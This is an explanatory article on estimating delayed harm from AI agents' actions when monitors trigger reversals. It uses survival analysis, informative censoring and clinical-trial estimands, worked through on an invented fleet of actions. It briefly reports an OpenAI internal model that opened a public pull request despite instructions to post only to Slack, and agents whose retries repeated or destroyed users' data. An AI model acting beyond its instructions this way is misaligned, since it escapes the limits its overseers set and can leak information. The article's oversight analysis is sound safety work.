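# Informative censoring when harmful AI actions are reverted or monitoring stops

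## Time to harm, censoring and the assumption of independence

Informative censoring is a problem in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to occur. Censoring means that follow-up on a case ends before the event has occurred, which leaves only a lower limit on the waiting time. It is informative when the cases that leave follow-up have a higher or lower future risk than those that stay. In a typical medical example, patients quit a drug trial because they are getting worse, so averaging over the remaining patients makes outcomes look better than they are.

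AI agents raise the same difficulty. An agent is a language model that can take actions such as editing code, sending messages, paying invoices and changing server settings. Some of these actions cause harm that nobody notices on the day. Deleting a backup, for example, does no damage until someone needs the backup. Delayed harm is harm that an executed action causes, or that comes to light, some time after the action. A company that runs agents would like to know how often this happens, but it is usually also trying to prevent it. An automated monitor gives each action a suspicion score, which estimates how likely the action is to be harmful, and staff or software undo the actions with the highest scores. Reversing an action cuts its consequences short, so if the monitor is any good, the actions that disappear from the data are the dangerous ones.

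### The clock, the event and the horizon

A delayed-harm rate needs a time period, since "2% of actions cause harm" could refer to the first hour or the first year. Time is counted separately for each action, starting when the agent executes it, so day 10 falls on different calendar dates for an action executed in March and one executed in June. The horizon is the last day for which the rate is reported, such as day 90.

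*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, recommends an end-point that nobody can misclassify, and so regards death from any cause as more reliable than death from one disease. By the same reasoning, "customer records left the company's network" is a better end-point than "the action contributed to a breach". The analyst also needs a rule for dating the harm. Suppose an agent opens a port in a firewall, an intruder uses it on day 20, and an audit finds the intrusion on day 60. Either date can serve as the time of harm, but a curve that mixes the two kinds of date has no clear meaning. Sometimes the audit shows only that the harm occurred between two inspections, which statisticians call interval censoring.

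The more common situation is right censoring, where the harm, if it ever comes, comes after follow-up ends. If an action ran yesterday and has done no damage so far, we know only that its time to harm exceeds one day. According to Clark and colleagues, right censoring happens when the study closes before the event, contact with the patient is lost, or some other event makes further follow-up impossible. For agents, the counterparts are the day-90 cutoff, an abandoned session or deleted log, and a reversal.

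Counting censored cases as if they had ended when observation stopped can badly distort results. *Many Steps into One* (2026) concerns agents that save a sequence of steps as one reusable macro. It reports how many times an agent uses a macro after an edit has made it stale and before a rule retires it. Under the counter-based rules, the macro had still not been retired in 28% to 69% of stale episodes, depending on the model, when the stream of 200,000 queries ended. A plain average counted each of these unfinished episodes by its uses so far. Estimates of the delay that allowed for the censoring were seven to eight times longer than that average.

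### Survival, hazard and the Kaplan–Meier product

Write $T$ for the time from execution to harm. The survival function is the probability of getting past time $t$ without harm:

$$S(t)=\Pr(T>t).$$

The delayed-harm rate by day $t$ is then $1-S(t)$. Clark and colleagues suggest plotting this quantity when events are rare, because a survival curve that stays close to 1 is hard to read.

The hazard is the chance of harm in the next short interval for a case not yet harmed. With time in whole days it is

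$$h(t)=\Pr(T=t\mid T\ge t),$$

and the two are linked by multiplication. To be unharmed after day 3, an action has to get through day 1, then day 2, then day 3:

$$S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr).$$

The standard way to estimate $S(t)$ from censored data dates from 1958, when Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, replaced each hazard in this product by an observed fraction. At each time $t_j$ when at least one harm occurs, count the harms $d_j$ and the cases $n_j$ that are unharmed and under observation just before. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is

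$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

A censored case counts towards $n_j$ only until it leaves. If no case leaves early, the terms cancel and the estimate is the share of cases still unharmed.

Kaplan and Meier's own example shows the benefit of multiplying the survival rates for successive periods. A laboratory puts 100 items on test at the start of 1955, and 70 fail within the year. In 1956 it adds 1,000 more, of which 750 fail in their first year. Of the 30 survivors from the first batch, 15 fail in their second year. The aim is to estimate the share of items that last two years. The first batch alone gives 15 out of 100, but this ignores the 1,000 later items. Dropping only the 250 items that survived their single year on test gives 15 out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. That calculation counts the later batch's failures but leaves out its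 survivors. Their estimate uses both batches for the first year, which 280 of 1,100 items survived (25.5%), and the first batch for the second year, which 15 of 30 survived (50%). Multiplying the two rates gives 12.7%.

The second factor relies on the assumption of independence. Nobody observed the 250 younger survivors through a second year, so the estimate gives them the same 50% chance of surviving it as the 30 items that were observed. This is reasonable in the example because the 250 left observation only because the study ended. If an engineer had removed them for making odd noises, the 30 would have been a poor guide to their survival. Kaplan and Meier assume for most of their paper that lifetime is independent of the time of loss, but they warn on the first page that in practice this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny".

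They also note that if the longest-followed case was still unharmed when observation stopped, the curve after that day could be anywhere from zero to its last estimated value. For example, 90 days of follow-up can't be used to estimate a rate for day 120.

### An invented fleet of 10,000 actions

In an invented example, a company's agents execute 10,000 actions, and the company follows each for up to 90 days. The monitor gives 9,000 of them low suspicion scores and 1,000 high ones. On day 1, before any harm has occurred, staff revert 800 of the high-score actions. Every other action stays in place and under observation until it causes harm or reaches day 90.

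| Suspicion score (invented data) | Actions | Reverted on day 1 | Left in place | Harms by day 90 | Harms per action left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| High | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 9,200 | 130 | 1.4% |

An analyst who treats the reversals as ordinary censoring has 9,200 actions at risk when the first harm arrives. Nobody leaves after that except by causing harm, so if the harms come one at a time the product collapses:

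$$\hat S(90)=\frac{9199}{9200}\times\frac{9198}{9199}\times\cdots\times\frac{9070}{9071}=\frac{9070}{9200}\approx 0.986.$$

The estimated delayed-harm rate is $130/9{,}200$, or 1.4%.

The order of events on day 1 matters slightly. Kaplan and Meier's convention is to treat a death and a loss recorded at the same age as if the death came first. If a real log held only dates, a harm stamped "day 1" would therefore be counted before a reversal with the same stamp, and the 800 would still be in the denominator for that harm. In the invented fleet, the reversals come first.

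The 1.4% figure depends on an unstated assumption about the 800 reverted actions. Leaving them out of the denominator gives the same rate as including them and assuming they would have caused harm at the average rate of the other 9,200, which is about 11 harms. But the reverted actions had high scores, and the high-score actions that stayed in place caused harm 20% of the time. If the 800 carried the same risk, leaving them in place would have added 160 harms. The total would then be 90 + 40 + 160 = 290, and the rate without reversal would be 2.9%, about twice the Kaplan–Meier figure.

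Clark and colleagues say that when few patients drop out, methods that assume non-informative censoring are likely to produce very little bias. This is sensible advice for cancer relapse, where a large share of patients have the event, but it applies poorly to rare harms. Only 8% of the fleet's actions are censored, but if 20% of those would have caused harm, they account for more than half of all the harm that would have occurred. The share of cases censored is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias, unless one also knows how the risk in those cases compares with a base rate of one or two in a hundred.

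Kaplan and Meier set out to estimate survival in the absence of losses, which for the fleet means survival if no actions were reverted. A company may well care instead about the share of actions that led to harm with reversals in place, which is 130 out of 10,000, or 1.3%, if the reverted actions did no damage later.

### Three kinds of censoring

Let $C$ be the time from execution to the end of follow-up. For each action, the analyst sees the earlier of $T$ and $C$ and knows which it was. For a reverted action, $T$ is the time at which harm would have occurred had the action stayed in place, or infinity if it never would have occurred.

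Independent censoring is censoring in which cases leaving follow-up have the same future risk as those that stay. In terms of hazards,

$$\Pr(T=t\mid T\ge t,\;C\ge t)=\Pr(T=t\mid T\ge t).$$

The fractions in the Kaplan–Meier product estimate the left-hand side, the hazard among cases still under observation, but the analyst wants the right-hand side, the hazard among all cases not yet harmed. The invented fleet would satisfy the equation if staff had picked the 800 actions at random from all 10,000, for example to test the undo button, because the remaining 9,200 would then have had the same mix of risks, apart from chance differences.

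Many authors call the assumption of independent censoring "non-informative censoring". *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which discusses COVID-19 data, notes that the two terms are often used interchangeably but have slightly different technical definitions.

Conditionally independent censoring is weaker: censoring is independent of harm among cases with the same recorded history, such as the same suspicion scores. Suppose staff had time to revert only 800 of the 1,000 high-score actions and took them in random order. High-score actions would still leave follow-up far more often than low-score ones, so the pooled figure of 1.4% would still be wrong. But within the high-score group the remaining 200 would be fair stand-ins for the missing 800. Estimating the rate in each group and combining the two by size gives

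$$0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 20\%=2.9\%.$$

The 2.9% estimate is therefore correct, up to sampling error, if censoring is independent given the score, but the fleet's data don't guarantee that independence.

A formal version, along with a way of making it true, appears in work by Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They ask how many responses a language model has to generate to a given prompt before one is unsafe. Here $T$ is the number of the first unsafe response, and $C$ is the number of responses the experimenters are willing to generate. They require

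$$C\perp T\mid X,$$

where $X$ is the prompt: among identical prompts, the budget carries no information about when the first unsafe response would come. The experimenters may give some prompts a larger budget than others, as long as they fix it before sampling begins. They may not look at the responses and adjust the budget as they go, because that would tie $C$ to $T$ and spoil the guarantee. A reversal does what Davidov and colleagues rule out. Someone looks at what the agent did and ends follow-up because of it. If the decision depends only on a recorded score, an analyst can still condition on that score. If it depends on something the reviewer saw and nobody wrote down, there is nothing to condition on.

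This last case is informative censoring that remains after adjustment. O'Reilly's *Sensitivity Analysis for Informative Censoring*, an extract from a textbook on survival analysis, illustrates it with 50 people still at risk just before some moment. Five drop out at that moment, all from a group of 20 with identical recorded characteristics. The censoring is informative if those five have systematically higher or lower hazards than the other 15. Matching on the recorded characteristics cannot remove the bias, because all 20 share them.

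In the invented fleet, reviewers might read all 1,000 high-score actions and leave in place the 200 that looked innocent on a closer look. The 800 they reverted would then be more likely to cause harm than the 200, and the rate without reversal would be above 2.9%. Or they might revert whatever was easy to undo, such as a changed setting, and leave the emails that had already gone out. The 800 could then be less likely to cause harm than the 200, and the rate without reversal would be below 2.9%. Both scenarios fit the table equally well, because the reversals prevented anyone from seeing the harm times that would distinguish them.

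### Survival analysis in studies of language models

Researchers have recently begun to use these tools on language models, mostly in settings where the troublesome kind of censoring cannot occur.

Some of this work measures hazard over task length instead of calendar time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute the task would take a human, which gives every agent a half-life measured in human working time. Under this model, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates plotted against task length cannot establish whether it does. Even if each task has a constant hazard,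 combining tasks with different hazards can produce a curve with a falling hazard, because the hard tasks fail early and the easy ones remain. Similarly, a fleet's hazard of delayed harm can decline over 90 days without any single action becoming safer.

Other studies do follow cases over time. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either claims the small reward, which ends the episode, or keeps waiting. The event is the first claim, and an agent that never claims is censored at step 20. Across 84,540 runs with models from eight families, 14,025 (16.6%) ended in a claim. The paper reports 17.6%, which appears to be an average over experimental conditions instead of over runs. It also reports Kaplan–Meier curves,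 but because no agent is censored before step 20, the estimate at that step is just the observed share of agents still waiting and does not depend on the assumption of independent censoring.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long a model keeps to a correct answer under pressure. After a model answered a question correctly, they sent up to eight prompts designed to talk it out of the answer, such as an appeal to expert opinion or a misleading suggestion. The event is the first inconsistent answer, and a conversation still correct after turn eight is censored there. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns. Here too the experimenters set the stopping point in advance, and it is the same for every conversation, however close it is to failing.

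Li and colleagues then built a monitor that raises an alert when the predicted chance of failure within the next two turns gets too high. They tested it retrospectively on 140 held-out conversations, so the alerts changed nothing. Of these conversations, 88 failed and 52 reached the end. The monitor gave at least one alert before the failure in 76% of the failing conversations, and at least one alert in 19% of the others. If each alert had ended its conversation, as a suspicion score can trigger a reversal, about 77 conversations would have dropped out, including about 67 that would otherwise have failed. About 21 of the remaining 63 conversations would have failed (33%), compared with 88 of the full 140 (63%).

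## Choosing which harm rate to estimate

A company whose staff revert suspicious actions can report two different delayed-harm rates. The harm rate under current oversight is the share of actions that lead to harm by a given day with reversals happening as they do now. The harm rate without reversal is the share that would lead to harm by that day if nobody reverted anything. Each rate is a different estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity an analyst sets out to estimate, including how events such as reversals are handled. The analyst has to choose the estimand before the method, because a method that suits one rate can be badly wrong for the other.

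In the invented fleet of 10,000 actions, the 9,200 actions left in place caused 130 harms by day 90. Both rates include those 130 harms and differ only in what they add for the 800 reverted actions. Let $r$ be the share of reverted actions that cause harm in spite of the reversal, and let $q$ be the share that would have caused harm if they had stayed in place. Then

$$R_{\text{current}}(90)=\frac{130+800\,r}{10{,}000},\qquad R_{\text{no reversal}}(90)=\frac{130+800\,q}{10{,}000}.$$

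If reversal fully prevents harm, $r$ is zero and the rate under current oversight is 1.3%. This figure needs no adjustment for reversals, because the company knows that 130 of the 10,000 actions caused harm and the other 9,870 did not.

The rate without reversal is harder to estimate because $q$ concerns events that did not happen. The earlier figure of 2.9% assumes that $q$ is 20%, the rate among the 200 high-score actions that stayed in place. The rate would be 1.7% if $q$ were 5%, and 4.5% if $q$ were 40%. The company could measure $r$ by watching the 800 reverted actions until day 90, but that would not help it estimate $q$.

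### Which decisions need which rate

Anyone reporting the harm that agents actually did should use the rate under current oversight. An insurer, for example, pays claims only on the 130 harms that occurred, not on the ones that reviewers prevented.

The rate without reversal is the right one for judging a model, because the rate under current oversight also depends on the reviewers. Suppose the company tries a second hypothetical model, which also executes 10,000 actions. It produces 2,000 high-score actions instead of 1,000, with the same risks of harm as before (20% for high scores and 1% for low ones). Staff work harder and revert 1,800 of the high-score actions. The 8,000 low-score actions cause 80 harms and the remaining 200 high-score actions cause 40, so the rate under current oversight is 1.2%, slightly lower than the first model's 1.3%. Without reversals, the second model would have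 caused 80 + 400 = 480 harms, a rate of 4.8% compared with 2.9% for the first. A customer with no reviewers who chose the second model for its 1.2% rate would see far more harm than expected.

Similarly, in trials of diabetes drugs, patients on placebo tend to have worse blood sugar, so they are more likely to start taking other drugs, some of which protect the heart. Rytgaard, Fong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimation of treatment effects in presence of differential use* that a plain comparison of the two groups can then understate the benefit of the drug on trial, because the extra drugs help the placebo group most, just as the extra reversals help the second model.

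A company that is thinking of relaxing its oversight needs to compare both rates, 1.3% and 2.9%. Reviewers are part of the reason only 1.3% of actions lead to harm, so the low rate is not evidence that they are unnecessary. If $q$ is 20%, ending reversals would add 160 harms, or one for every five reversals that staff no longer make. If the company only plans to halve the number of reversals, it needs the rate under that plan, which will lie between the two.

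### Events that change the outcome and events that hide it

Designers of clinical trials face the same choice because patients stop taking the drug under study, switch to another or add a second one. The standard guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019) from ICH, an international council that sets common technical standards for medicines.

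The addendum separates two situations that an analyst might otherwise record with the same censoring flag. An intercurrent event happens after treatment begins and affects what later measurements mean or whether they can exist. Missing data are measurements that would have been useful but that nobody collected. In ICH's example of a cancer trial, a patient's switch to another treatment is an intercurrent event, and the researchers have to decide what they want to know about such patients. If the trial ends before a patient has had the outcome being studied, the data are missing, and the researchers need a statistical method to handle them.

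A reversal is an intercurrent event because it stops or alters the harm, while a deleted log is missing data. If an agent opens a firewall port and the log is later deleted, the port stays open and an intruder can still use it. The 1.3% figure needs no adjustment for reversals, but it would need one if the company had deleted the logs of some actions before day 90.

People who apply the guideline still disagree about what counts as an intercurrent event. *Topics requiring clarification* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a list of questions for ICH, describes a dispute about blood samples that a laboratory has mishandled. Some call the mishandling an intercurrent event because there is no measurement. Others reply that the patient's blood did have a value and the laboratory failed to obtain it. Fletcher and colleagues want ICH to distinguish clearly between an outcome that no longer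 exists, such as the blood pressure of a dead patient, and one that nobody managed to measure. Under that distinction, a deleted log resembles the mishandled sample, because the harm still either happened or did not.

Abandoning a session can end only the observation, or it can also change the outcome. If a user closes the window after an agent has changed a payroll rule, the rule remains in force and only the observation has ended. But if the user walks away while the agent is halfway through moving a database, and the agent stops because nobody approves the next step, leaving has changed what happens to the data. It may have prevented serious damage or left the database only partly moved.

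ICH warns that the label "loss to follow-up" can hide this kind of difference, since the patient may have stopped the treatment because it wasn't working. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (Oodally, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons patients leave trials, including side effects and disappointment at getting the standard treatment. A log entry that reads "session ended" is equally uninformative. To classify the case, an analyst needs to know why the user left, and whether the agent stopped and its actions stayed in place.

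The estimand must include a rule for each intercurrent event the analyst has identified. ICH describes five strategies, each corresponding to a different question about reversals. The answers below use the first invented fleet and assume that reversal fully prevents harm.

| ICH strategy | Question about the fleet | Answer (invented data) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How many actions lead to harm, whether or not staff revert them? | 130 of 10,000 (1.3%) |
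| Hypothetical | How many would lead to harm if nobody reverted anything? | 290 of 10,000 (2.9%), if $q$ is 20% |
| Composite variable | How many lead to harm or to a reversal? | 930 of 10,000 (9.3%) |
| While on treatment | How many lead to harm before anyone reverts them? | 130 of 10,000 (1.3%) |
| Principal stratum | Among actions that reviewers let stand, how many lead to harm? | 130 of 9,200 (1.4%) |

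The treatment-policy strategy gives the harm rate under current oversight, and the hypothetical strategy gives the harm rate without reversal. The bottom row has the same value as the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the fleet, 1.4%. This is a correct answer to a question about the actions that reviewers miss, but a poor estimate of the rate without reversal.

The composite figure is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on the reviewers, so it can mislead as a measure of how troublesome a model is. If reviewers became more cautious and reverted twice as many actions, the figure would rise steeply without any change in the model.

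The while-on-treatment figure matches the treatment-policy figure only because $r$ is zero in this example. A company that stops tracking an action as soon as someone reverts it is in effect using the while-on-treatment strategy, and will miss any later harm.

Fletcher and colleagues point out an apparent contradiction in ICH's definition of the treatment-policy strategy, which describes the intercurrent event as both irrelevant to the effect of interest and part of the treatment. The second description fits agents better. The 1.3% harm rate is for the whole system of model, monitor and reviewers, and replacing any of them could change it. ICH suggests reporting the treatment-policy result together with the share of patients who had the intercurrent event. For the fleet, this would mean reporting that 1.3% of actions led to harm and that staff reverted 8%. A reader comparing the two invented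 models would then see that staff reverted 8% of actions for one and 18% for the other, and would have reason to doubt that the models were equally safe.

### What "no reversal" means

One objection to the rate without reversal is that it doesn't describe a definite situation. If a reviewer had not reverted a bad configuration change on day 1, an engineer might have noticed it on day 3, or a failed nightly test might have led someone to it. Whether the change "would have caused harm" depends on how many of these later chances to catch it we assume remain.

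ICH raises the same difficulty about the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication". It could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient is assumed not to need it, and the second reading imagines a healthier patient. Similarly, "if the action is not reverted" could mean that the company has turned off the ability to revert actions, or that the action looked harmless enough for the reviewer to leave it alone. A decision about oversight calls for the first reading, because the second replaces dangerous actions with safer ones.

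The objection can be answered by defining the alternative policy precisely. For example, the policy could be that nobody reverts any action for 90 days, while firewalls, backups and automated tests continue to work as they do now. The definition must also cover whether an engineer who happens to notice a mistake may fix it. It need not cover how the company would clean up after a harm, because follow-up ends at the first harm.

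Different policies can give quite different rates. Suppose $q$ is 20% in the invented fleet, so the reversals prevented 160 harms, half of which would have occurred after day 14. If nobody reverts the 800 actions for 90 days, the rate is 2.9%. If an audit reverts the same 800 actions on day 14 instead of day 1, only 80 of the 160 harms occur, and the rate is 210 out of 10,000, or 2.1%. Both are rates without early reversal, and which one is relevant depends on the policy being considered. A company that plans to replace its daily review with a fortnightly audit needs the 2.1% rate, and a customer with no review at all needs the 2.9% rate.

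Medical researchers have been this specific. In *Living forwards or understanding backwards?*, Liang, Türkmen and colleagues (2026) studied about 13,000 British patients taking statins, many of whom did not keep up with their prescriptions. They asked how much lower the patients' average LDL cholesterol would have been with full adherence in every interval than with no adherence at all.

Even with such a precise question, their main methods need several assumptions. One, called consistency, is that if a patient's actual history matches the hypothetical one, the outcome we see is the one the patient would have had in the hypothetical. For the fleet, this means that an action staff left in place must turn out just as it would have under a policy of leaving everything in place. This could fail if reviewers who hesitate over an action but let it stand monitor it afterwards, which they wouldn't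 do under a no-reversal policy. The 200 high-score actions in the fleet would then look safer than they would have been without anybody watching.

A clearly defined policy can also differ too much from what has happened for the data to show its effect. Rytgaard and colleagues consider what a drug's effect would be if no patient ever took any of the other medications, and warn that real data typically cannot support such a comparison. Some kinds of patient almost always end up taking them, so the data include very few who didn't. Rytgaard and colleagues propose less extreme hypotheticals, in which the two groups take the other medications equally often and at rates closer to those in the trial.

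The fleet has 200 high-score actions that stayed in place, which give at least some evidence about the other 800. But if reviewers always revert one kind of action, such as deleting a production database, no data can show what happens when they don't. A more sensible alternative policy would be to keep reverting those deletions and leave everything else in place for 90 days. Few companies need to know how much harm would follow if they never reverted the deletions, but a company might actually adopt this narrower policy. It therefore fits ICH's request for hypothetical conditions that are relevant to the decision at hand.

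### Reversals that leave something behind

All the figures so far for current oversight assume that $r$ is zero. This is plausible if the agent changed a setting that nothing had yet used, and the company changed it back. It is much less plausible if the agent sent an email or paid an invoice, because restoring the company's own records doesn't change what the email's recipient knows or recover the payment.

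*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep memories and other records between sessions. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers included a rollback mechanism of any kind, whereas 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include mechanisms for restoring an agent's internal state, compensating after a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the number that can undo external effects is almost certainly lower than 27. The survey covers research literature, so it doesn't measure how often companies can undo agents' actions in practice, but it gives little reason to assume that they usually can.

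Restoring internal state can be incomplete too. Ding and colleagues note that reverting a change to a codebase usually doesn't revert the agent's memory. If the agent saved a bad fix as a useful lesson, reverting the code leaves that lesson in memory, where the agent could use it again.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an external effect that persisted after the action was reversed. An internal model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it also opened a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public GitHub repository of a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used its method. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from another AI model, Opus 4.7, during an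 evaluation by Prime Intellect.

Here the contestants gained a better training method. But if the pull request had contained a customer's password, closing it would have been just as late, and logging the action as "reverted" would have wrongly implied that the harm was undone.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for incomplete recovery by defining a safe state as one in which the original harm has been mitigated or remediated "to the extent possible". One of its examples is an agent that installs a malicious update and so enrols a computer in a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Removing the update may stop the computer from joining further attacks, but it does not undo the harm to victims of earlier ones.

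They also collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans and found that people generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if these were somewhat less thorough. When two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). So two reviewers may well disagree on whether an action has been properly reverted, and some logged reversals will be quick fixes.

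An attempt to fix a problem can also cause new harm. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code failed partway through a task, after some of its changes had taken effect. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for tasks such as shopping and payments. Typically an agent saw the error, rewrote the code and reran it without checking what the first attempt had done.

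The agent went on to do something harmful in 30 of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate the rate at 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In four it destroyed existing data, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled earlier, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30 cases, the damage remained when the agent's run ended.

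It would be wrong to use 24.6% as the fleet's value of $r$, because these agents were trying to finish a task, whereas a reviewer is trying to undo one. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, more than half came from one small model, and language models did most of the labelling. Some of the new mistakes might have happened without an earlier failure. But undoing a half-finished task also requires knowing which changes took effect, and a reviewer or script that guesses wrong can delete things the agent never touched. An automatic check might miss this harm too. A rule that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicated effects but only 41% of all the harm.

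Harm caused by a reversal would not have occurred without it, so that harm belongs in the rate under current oversight but not in the rate without reversal. To measure it, the company has to keep following reverted actions until day 90. Many logging systems make this awkward because "reverted" looks like a final status. ICH similarly points out that trial patients who stop treatment can usually still be measured afterwards.

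If 5% of the 800 reverted actions in the invented fleet led to harm anyway, there would be 40 more harms, and the rate under current oversight would be 1.7% instead of 1.3%. With $q$ at 20%, the reversals would still be well worth making, since they would prevent a net 120 harms. Reverting low-score actions, however, could cause more harm than it prevents. Leaving 1,000 of them alone would lead to about 10 harms, while reverting them all would lead to about 20 if 2% of reversals went wrong.

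## How reversal, abandonment and deleted logs distort the estimate

The Kaplan–Meier method gives actions that leave follow-up the same future risk as the actions that remain. The resulting error has a simple form when all the losses fall on one day. Suppose $m$ of $N$ actions leave on that day, before causing any harm. Let $p_{\text{stay}}$ be the share of the remaining unharmed actions that cause harm between then and day 90, and let $p_{\text{lost}}$ be the share of the lost actions that would cause harm over the same period if they stayed in place. The estimate then differs from the harm rate without reversal by

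$$\text{error}=\frac{m}{N}\left(p_{\text{stay}}-p_{\text{lost}}\right).$$

For the 800 reversals in the invented fleet, assuming the reverted actions had a 20% risk, this gives 0.08 × (1.4% − 20%), or about −1.5 percentage points. This is the gap between the earlier figures of 1.4% and 2.9%.

The company can count $m$ and $N$ and estimate $p_{\text{stay}}$ from the actions it still follows, but it cannot observe $p_{\text{lost}}$. The main clue to its value is who or what ended follow-up, and what information that decision was based on.

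### Reversals

When a reviewer or an automated rule reverts an action because it looks dangerous, $p_{\text{lost}}$ is usually high and the estimate is too low. But people also revert actions because they are duplicates or because plans have changed. If those actions are safer than average, removing them makes the estimate too high.

Rejected pull requests provide some evidence on the mix of reasons. People probably reject pull requests for much the same reasons that they revert actions, although rejected code never takes effect. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. In 35.7% they found clear signs that the agent had failed, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow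 reasons, such as duplicating another request. For the remaining 33.1% they could not establish a reason, often because someone had closed the request without comment.

Clear failures made up 47.8% of the rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24.2% for Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. Peralta and colleagues think the difference partly reflects the working habits of the projects that use each agent. Assuming that every rejection signals a bad change would therefore be a bigger mistake for Devin than for Codex. Even a clear failure is a weaker sign of delayed harm than it sounds, because delayed harm is more likely to come from changes that pass the tests than from code that immediately and visibly breaks the build.

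Some pull requests are closed without anyone judging the work. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes one that closed after Devin posted a comment citing inactivity. Such cases may be common, because *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), summarising an earlier study, lists abandonment by reviewers among the main reasons for rejection, along with duplicates and failing builds or tests.

Treating these cases as random losses would be a mistake. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that the unmerged ones tended to be somewhat larger. A large change takes longer to review and has more places where a mistake could go unnoticed, so the pull requests lost to inattention could be riskier than the rest even if nobody has noticed the risk.

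Suppose the staff in the invented fleet had reverted 800 low-score actions, because these were easy to undo, and had left all 1,000 high-score actions in place. The remaining 9,200 actions would cause 82 + 200 = 282 harms, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 3.1%, slightly above the true 2.9%. The error is small because a lost action can't have a risk below zero. Even if all 800 were harmless, the estimate would be too high by only 8% of 3.1%, or a quarter of a percentage point. Reverting 800 dangerous actions, by contrast, cut the estimate in half.

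Some actions cannot be undone, so they stay in place however alarming they look. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's Claude model classified nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 80 of the fleet's 10,000 actions would be irreversible. If most of the 80 had high scores, they would make up a large part of the 200 high-score actions that stayed in place, and an analyst would be judging the risk of reverted settings partly from actions like sent emails.

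How strongly a reversal indicates danger can also change when other safeguards change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans sent actions to an automated classifier by default instead of asking the user. Both checks happen before an action runs, so anything they stop never enters the delayed-harm data. But if the classifier blocks dangerous commands that users used to approve without much thought, reviewers will have fewer dangerous actions to revert, and a reversal in September may be weaker evidence of danger than one in July.

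An agent may also respond to a block by taking a different action. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that the agent can often narrow the action or choose a different tool. The replacement is a new case, with follow-up time measured from when it runs.

### Abandoned sessions

Users stop using an agent both when it has finished the job and when they have given up on it, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Most published figures are for interruptions, in which a user stops the agent partway through a turn (the work it does in response to one prompt). Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 4.5% in almost 18,000 logged sessions, mostly with Claude Code. In another 45.7%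 of turns, users let the agent finish and then pushed back, for example by reporting that its fix didn't work.

Follow-up can continue after an interruption, because the user can give a new instruction and carry on. An analyst who dropped each session at its first interruption would lose many sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent from turn to turn, 19% of four-turn sessions by new users and 31% of those by experienced users would include at least one interruption. The analyst would therefore lose a larger share of experienced users' sessions, which may involve harder tasks.

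Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Only these two groups, 14% in total, clearly suggest that the work had gone well. Corrections suggest trouble, but a user may also step in to supply a fact before the agent has done any damage.

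Some interruptions happen before the agent starts the work it has planned. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interruptions, the last tool call was the step in which the agent finishes planning and is ready to begin, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Stopping an agent at that point prevents actions from running but doesn't hide any that have already run.

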